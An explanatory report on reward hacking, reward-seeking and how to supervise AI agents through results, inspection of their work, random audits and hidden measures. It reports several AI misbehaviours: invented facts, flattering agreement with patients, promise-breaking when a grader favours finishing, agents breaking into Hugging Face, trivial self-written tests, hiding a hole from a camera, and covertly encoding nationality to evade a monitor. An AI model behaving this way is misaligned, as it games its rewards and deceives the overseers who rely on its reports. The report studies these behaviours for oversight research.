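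The researchers also rewarded a model for biographies that were detailed, accurate and well written, and it learned to invent facts because the extra detail raised its reward more than the errors lowered it. The multitask model predicts this shift towards whatever is easiest to score on. A more capable judge that flagged answers more readily cut the rate of invention by 86 percentage points. But Wong and colleagues conclude that none of their methods fully prevented reward hacking without some loss of performance.

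### Attention to the grader

Training on test results could teach a model to write good code, to exploit particular tests, or to work out what will score well with its grader, which is usually another program. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls the last of these reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking. A program that drove in circles in a boat-racing game to collect points was hacking its reward, but it wasn't reward-seeking because it had no concept of reward. A model that decides not to cheat because the grader would probably detect it is seeking reward without hacking it.

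This model would get the same results as one that wanted to do the job well, so sanctions based on results would apply equally to both. The two would behave differently only when the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants, or when the model thinks nobody is checking.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed in order to create a conflict between what a grader rewards and what the developer's leadership prefers. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of thousands of invented documents. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task while its leadership preferred honesty, and in the other set these preferences were reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. To check the method, they applied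 it to models they had trained to please users, leadership or the grader, and it correctly identified which of the three each model had been trained to please.

They used two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
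|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. The researchers also tested trivial choices, such as which quotation marks to use in code, on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the tendency to side with the grader over users or leadership rose during training, while choices between the other authorities changed much less. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for an ordinary version and 86 for one trained to cheat on tests.

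In tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 acted to please the grader in about 40% of cases but discussed it in about 30%, so reading their reasoning would not have revealed all of this behavior.

The finding may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect may require more training than Olmo 3 received, or different tasks. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested. Their documents may also have drawn attention to honesty in general, since both sets of documents made the earlier version of o3 keep its promise more often than before.

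Meinke, one of Højmark's co-authors, thinks that reward-seeking is now common and that it explains why OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Meinke argues that training had surely never rewarded that act, so the agents must have been applying a general habit of pursuing a high score. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

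### Why training might favour reward-seeking

Training can only reinforce what a model already does some of the time. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict which behaviours will spread. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of attempts, and those attempts score Ā above the average on a standardised scale, then each batch of training raises the logarithm of the behaviour's weight by

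Δθ = κη · π · Ā,

where κη is a constant that depends on the training method. The report describes 318 training runs and finds that a behaviour's starting frequency and its advantage together predict its spread better than the starting frequency alone.

Because π appears in the formula, rare behaviours take a long time to spread. A behaviour with a constant advantage over its only alternative takes about nine times as long to reach half of all attempts if it starts in one attempt in 1,000 as it does if it starts in one in 100. In a population like Mohseni's, where variants multiply according to the resources they keep, it would take only about one and a half times as long. A developer who removes most of a bad habit before this kind of training may therefore delay its return by much more than a customer could by dropping most of the bad systems on the market.

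The variety of the training tasks may matter too. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce a framework for measuring how strongly training favours each trait of a model. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task. For example, if the same amount of training is spread over 100 kinds of task instead of one, a skill useful for only one of them gets a hundredth of the practice, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards gets as much as before.

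Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar argument about any single goal that applies in every context. But the argument also applies to general skills that developers want, such as reading instructions carefully and checking one's own work. Varied training favours reward-seeking over these skills only if reward-seeking adds more to the score or was more common at the start. Developers can influence both, for instance by fixing tests that reward guessing what the grader checks.

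### When training improved the skill itself

Training on results often teaches the intended skill. When Wong and colleagues closed the loophole in their coding tests, the same small model became much better at programming. Models trained on the outcomes of real events also became better at forecasting.

*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) shows that an AI system's behaviour can depend heavily on the details of the reward. Rosu and Wang trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. At first they scored each investigation separately, in two ways. Haiku exploited both, either by manufacturing alarming findings or by reporting conclusions it hadn't established.

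Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, a method that was harder to exploit. They also made half of the training cases ones with nothing to find, so that false alarms would count against the auditor. Haiku's score for audit quality rose to 72.7, above the 68.0 of the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it raised almost no false alarms. Its investigations also became more realistic without a separate reward for realism. Its skill at auditing carried over to harder targets of a different kind. However, because the judge read the investigations, this success owes as much to inspection as to results.

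In all these cases, the model had few ways to raise its score except by doing the work better. A forecaster cannot change an election, and Wong and colleagues' model could no longer interfere with its tests. Nitrogen is a good signal for the same reason. It also helps if honest attempts succeed fairly often. When they almost never do, training has little good work to reinforce, and any loophole the model happens to find will score much better than its honest attempts.

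### From training to sanctions after deployment

Most of the evidence on coding models concerns rewards during training, but companies usually sanction a coding agent after its developer has released it. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats training rewards and sanctions after release as the same process. A training loop carries successful instances of a model into the next round, and a customer gives the next job to the instance that completed the last one. In both cases, what an instance does determines whether it is kept. The paper's model therefore depends only on how often each action earns a reward in each situation, not on who gives the reward or why. If an automated scorer checks only whether an agent finished its task, finishing earns a reward every time, even where a person would have objected.

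Training involves far more selection than a monthly review does. Each of Wong and colleagues' coding runs scored 256 answers at each of 400 steps, about 100,000 in all, and training adjusted the model after every step. A company that reviews five coding agents once a month makes 60 judgments a year, and none of them alters a model. Its reviews are much less likely to create a new form of cheating, although they could easily favour an agent that already cheats.

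The training evidence is most relevant when a developer sanctions a model by using results from deployment as training rewards, as Cursor does with its users' responses. Pleasing users may be easier than helping them. Wong and colleagues tested this with simulated medical questions, giving a model 1 point for a correct answer and half a point for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. The model learned to agree with the patients, even though correct answers would have earned more points.

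The evidence is less relevant when a company only moves work between models that have finished training, because the models then learn nothing from the sanction. It is even less relevant to penalties on developers, because experiments on models cannot show how managers would respond.

Finished models do keep habits they learned in training, though, and this could change how sanctions work. Sanctions showed little sign of deterring models in the simulated town and the common-pool game, but the later version of o3 responded very strongly when it believed its grader rewarded honesty. A reward-seeking model might be easy to deter where it expects somebody to measure its conduct but unreliable elsewhere, including on harms that appear late or that nobody measures. However, Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs about a grader, and the threat of losing customers to a competitor may not affect a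 model the same way.

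## Results combined with inspection of the work

A company that sanctions a coding agent based on its revert rate can also read some of the agent's code. People disagree about how much the company should rely on each kind of evidence, because AI systems can learn to exploit both.

### The case for judging the work

In 2022 Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant, argued that developers should supervise how AI systems reach their answers instead of training them on results. Its first reason was that many important tasks have no results to train on. For example, developers can't wait thirty years to score a forecast of a vaccine's long-term effects. But people already trust some work without having seen results from similar work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Archaeologists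 date the oldest stone tools by reasoning about the sediment around them.

Ought proposes breaking a long task into short ones that people can judge separately. To answer whether iron supplements would help a particular person, an AI system would first clarify the question and then search for studies. It would check whether each study was a randomised trial and whether the participants resembled that person. People could check each step even if they never learned whether the supplements helped.

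The second reason was gaming. A capable system trained on results will eventually corrupt a sensor or an institution if that is easier than doing the work.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that come after it, so a model can learn to do something harmless-looking now because it makes a high score easier later. MONA gives each action credit only for

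*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can research the question for as long as they like, but must not base the estimate on what the action actually led to. The model then gains nothing by preparing a trick for later, even one that the overseer would never notice.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training produced trivially easy tests and bad code that passed them. The MONA model got lower scores during training but did better on proper tests that the researchers had held back.

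In the second setting, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten version to decide on each loan. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe applicants' finances more negatively for some nationalities, which let it use nationality in the decision without mentioning it. The MONA model did about as well as a model can without knowing nationality.

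The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. The ordinary agent used one block to hide the hole from the camera and then pushed both blocks in, while the MONA agent pushed in only one.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers. It can also make a system less capable, because the system won't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Go experts initially thought one of AlphaGo's best-known moves was a blunder, and a version trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems and suggest better monitoring first.

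### The case for judging results

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should judge a business plan by whether the business succeeds and medical advice by whether patients get better. Raters tend to reward agreement, and when they lack expertise they also rely on signs such as length, fluency and confidence, so a system trained on their approval learns to be convincing. An outcome "cannot be flattered", so the system can exploit only the gap between the outcome and its measurement. Evaluators can narrow that gap by choosing the measure in advance and using scoring rules that reward honest probabilities, such as the Brier score.

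What people observe of an outcome can differ widely from the outcome itself. Flattery won't change a result, but a system can keep people from seeing it, for example by blocking a camera. Where nobody can observe the outcome, Kazeev and Phan would use proxies that correlate with it, which exposes their approach to Goodhart's law.

Kazeev and Phan raise a harder objection to their own proposal. If a system exaggerates how well a treatment works, patients may be more likely to keep taking it, and their health may improve. A system rewarded only for patients' health would learn to lie to them. More accurate measurement would not help, since the patients really are healthier. They respond by making honesty a constraint that no result can outweigh. But health outcomes can't show whether a system was honest, so their proposal also requires inspection, with someone checking what the system said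 against what it believed.

Ought's position has the opposite weakness. Engineers trust the parts of a telescope partly because they have tested them, and people generally learn which steps to trust from earlier results. In a new field without such results, an inspector may have only a plausible theory to rely on, like the doctors who trusted drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats.

### Feedback on each step

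Researchers have compared the two approaches most directly in mathematics, where a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues found that training on final answers gave about the same accuracy as feedback on each step, with less labelling. Step-level feedback, or an approximation of it, led to fewer errors in the reasoning. They recommended judging results where a reliable and complete measure exists, and judging steps elsewhere. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues applied step-level feedback to harder problems and found that it was better than feedback on final answers at picking out correct solutions.

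*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) nevertheless describes most reinforcement learning for reasoning as relying on outcome rewards alone. A reader of Ought's essay had predicted in a comment that whoever maintained a step-by-step system would be strongly tempted to optimise the whole system for the final result.

Training on results can also improve inspection. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models rewarded only for their final judgment of a piece of work also got better at finding its first wrong step. On tasks done by AI agents, their accuracy at this rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average. The gains were larger in mathematics, where checking an answer usually means checking each step. An agent may fail by leaving something out, and then there may be no wrong step to find.

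Rewarding individual steps can make results worse even when every rewarded step is sensible. Suppose a coding agent can either reproduce a bug before fixing it, which leads to a working fix 90% of the time, or start editing at once, which works 60% of the time. An inspector gives one point for each sensible edit. The agent makes one edit if it reproduces the bug first and three if it doesn't, so it earns more points by choosing the approach that works less often.

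Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give the exact condition for avoiding this. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far. Let *A*_step(*h*) be the actions that lead to the highest total step reward, and *A*_result(*h*) the actions that lead to the best final result. Maximising step rewards always gives the best result if and only if

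*A*_step(*h*) ⊆ *A*_result(*h*) for every *h*.

In the example, *A*_step contains only "edit at once" and *A*_result contains only "reproduce the bug", so the condition fails. Potential-based shaping is one way to meet it. The inspector gives the state of the work a score Φ and rewards each step by the change in Φ. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final Φ minus the initial Φ. If the inspector sets Φ to zero for all finished work, every route earns the same total from its steps, so only the result can make one route's total reward higher than another's.

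Wu and colleagues' condition, that step rewards preserve the highest-scoring behaviour, is useful only if the result is a good measure. In the programming experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, trivial tests made it easy to get a high score, and step rewards that met the condition would have preserved that trick too. MONA breaks the condition on purpose. Developers should therefore want step rewards that meet it if they trust the measure, and should be willing to accept a lower score if they don't.

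### What inspection finds that scores miss

Epoch AI gives models tasks its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grades the output against the standards it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met that standard, including the two that topped Epoch's index of benchmark results. A company could therefore pick the top model on the index and still get work that Epoch would not accept from an employee.

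The grading also revealed mistakes that a count of finished reports would not. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, gave the models it was testing too little room to answer. As a result, 22% of runs returned nothing, which Astra presented as an important finding about those models. However, the tasks came from one organisation, whose standards for things like charts are partly a matter of taste. The grades also don't show which model would earn a customer more money.

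A system's own account of its work can mislead inspectors who read nothing else. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, told six models to open files one at a time, without using scripts or other agents. Under default conditions, none complied in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure all ten times and then ignored it. The models followed instructions for keeping an audit trail 97% of the time, but those for masking private information only 4% of the time. When Shin took away the tools that made the shortcut possible, compliance rose from 0% to about 75%.

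Logs of the models' tool calls showed what the models had done. Nine people who read only the models' text could not identify any of the 15 sessions in which a model had complied. Shin argues that no observer could reliably tell from text alone whether a model had complied. The theorem behind this claim shows that an observer cannot extract information that a text doesn't contain, but some texts may contain clues. AI auditors did better than the human readers but found only 40% of cases. The models tested are fairly old, and newer ones may follow procedures better.

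People may have to inspect the work to explain a harmful result, even when the result itself is obvious. For example, METR had to examine the behaviour and reasoning of OpenAI's agents to find out why they had broken into Hugging Face.

### Inspecting after a bad result

The combination that takes the least effort is to inspect work only when it turns out badly, as courts do in negligence cases. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, applied a version of this to training in mathematics. A model tries each problem several times, and training favours the attempts that do better than the others. If every attempt fails, the model cannot learn from the results. Before training, the smaller of the two models they trained failed every attempt on 45.6% of one set of problems. VeriGate uses a second model to score each step only when every attempt fails.

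The smaller model's average accuracy across six sets of test problems depended heavily on how the researchers used the step scores:

| What the training rewarded | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answers | 24.8% |
| Step scores, multiplied into one score | 10.0% |
| Step scores, credited step by step | 21.7% |
| Final answers, with step scores only when every attempt failed | 27.8% |

Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one. In percentage points, the gains are 3.0 and 1.6. Another method that used only final answers reached 26.6% with the smaller model, so VeriGate's advantage is modest. The failure of multiplied step scores is more striking, though it almost disappeared with the larger model. In a separate comparison, a model trained this way had learned to satisfy only the scorer used in training, receiving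 0.51 from it but 0.03 from a different one.

After deployment, inspecting bad results protects careful agents that were unlucky, because the company can clear them before imposing a sanction. Suppose an agent is careless on 100 of 1,000 tasks. As in the earlier example, it fails on 20% of tasks when it is careless and 10% when it is careful. The company inspects 110 failures and finds that 20 of them, or 18%, involved carelessness, compared with 10% in a random sample of tasks. But the other 80 careless tasks succeeded, so a company that inspects only failures will miss most of the carelessness, including any that could one day cause a disaster.

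The inspector should preferably not know how the work turned out, to avoid the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found. The company could include some successful tasks among those inspected and hide the results. Hiding them also keeps the inspector from approving whatever led to a good result, which would still be judging by results. In the MONA experiments, Farquhar and colleagues based the overseer's approval on how a frozen copy of the model later decided the loan, and the trained model again found a way to pass on the applicant's nationality.

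### Random audits

Audits can cover successful work as well. Suppose a company audits a random share *q* of tasks and imposes a penalty *S* whenever it finds cheating. If a provider gains *g* by cheating on a task, and the audits make no mistakes, honesty pays better when

*q* · *S* > *g*.

If audits catch cheating with probability *d* and wrongly flag honest work with probability *f*, the condition becomes

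*q* · (*d* − *f*) · *S* > *g*.

Suppose the provider of a coding agent saves $2 on each task by skipping the tests, and the penalty is $100. With perfect audits, the company has to check just over 2% of tasks to make skipping unprofitable. If the audits catch 80% of skipped tests and wrongly flag 5% of honest work, it has to check about 2.7%. At $40 per audit, this costs about $1.07 per task, compared with $40 for inspecting everything.

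A penalty of $1,000 would reduce the audit rate to 0.27% and the cost to 11 cents per task. An honest provider would lose about 13 cents per task to false alarms under either penalty, because the larger one would come less often. But a single false alarm would cost it ten times as much, and the larger sum won't deter a provider that can't pay it.

The provider must also be unable to tell which tasks the company will audit. The company can ensure this by choosing them at random after the work is finished. Keeping the choice unpredictable matters even more for models that behave well mainly when they expect to be checked, as the later version of o3 seemed to.

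Audits can support selection even if the agent doesn't anticipate them. An agent that is careless on one task in ten succeeds 89% of the time, compared with 90% for an agent that is always careful. The company would need about 8,000 results to tell them apart. With the audit above, inspectors would flag the careless agent's work 12.5% of the time and the careful agent's 5% of the time, so by the same formula the company would need only about 110 audits, which would cost $4,400.

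Auditing a sample of tasks works much less well for rare misconduct. If an agent cheats once in 10,000 tasks, an audit rate of 2.7% has only about a 2% chance of catching that case. The company should inspect every action that could do great damage, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries it out. It can then save money on routine work by auditing less as an agent builds up a good record. Epoch did something similar when it dropped a simple chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first try. Its staff now partly automate that work.

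### Several measures, some of them undisclosed

A company can also use several measures and keep some secret. It might tell a provider that it tracks reverts, and privately track how long engineers spend repairing the code. An agent that lowers its revert rate by making changes hard to undo would then look worse on the hidden measure. Farquhar and colleagues exposed their model's trick with tests they had held back, and Agrawal and colleagues did the same with a second scorer.

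Each extra measure costs money to collect, though even a noisy one can add information. A secret measure does little to deter any particular shortcut, because a provider can't respond to a standard it doesn't know about. It may also seem unfair to lose business for an undisclosed reason. The company could reduce this problem by publishing what it expects, such as maintainable code, and keeping only the exact test secret.

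Hidden measures also become less reliable with use, because developers can learn about a measure from the pattern of agents a company chooses with it. A hidden measure that resembles the public one may fail even if it never leaks, as the judges not used in training did in Wong and colleagues' experiment. It should therefore rely on a different kind of evidence from the public measure, such as repair hours instead of another AI system's opinion of the code.

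### Capped rewards

Weaker sanctions reduce the pressure to exploit a measure at every level, while a cap removes that pressure only above a chosen point. In the grid experiment, the whole task was to push in one block, so a limit of one point per game would have left the agent no reason to hide the hole from the camera. Similarly, a company could treat all revert rates below 2% as equally good, so an agent would gain nothing by making only trivial changes to reach 0.1%.

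A drawback of the cap is that excellent work earns no more than good work. The company also has to know roughly how well an honest system can do. In the loan experiment, the researchers knew what score was possible without using nationality, and the ordinarily trained model exceeded it. A score that seems too good to be true should lead to an inspection, as a very bad one does. But a cap would not have stopped the model that wrote trivial tests for itself, because an honest programmer can also pass every test.

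### Measurement that the system cannot influence

A measure is hardest to tamper with if the system has no part in producing it. The logs in Shin's experiments came from the software that ran the tools, so a model could not change them by describing its work differently. Similarly, a company could have its own engineers decide which changes count as reverts, or pay an outside firm to count them. For the same reason, customer-service vendors should not count their own resolved conversations.

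Inspecting the work costs money and requires access to records that a provider may want to keep private. An outside evaluator chosen and paid by the provider may hesitate to report bad results. The customer can pay instead, but a customer that gets money back for every failure has an incentive to find failures.

Separation doesn't guarantee a good measurement, either. The monitor in the loan experiment was a separate model that training did not change, and it read everything the trained model wrote, yet it found almost nothing to penalise. The researchers detected the hidden use of nationality by changing only the nationality on each application and checking whether the decisions got worse. They didn't have to understand how the model had encoded the information, but they had to suspect that nationality might matter.
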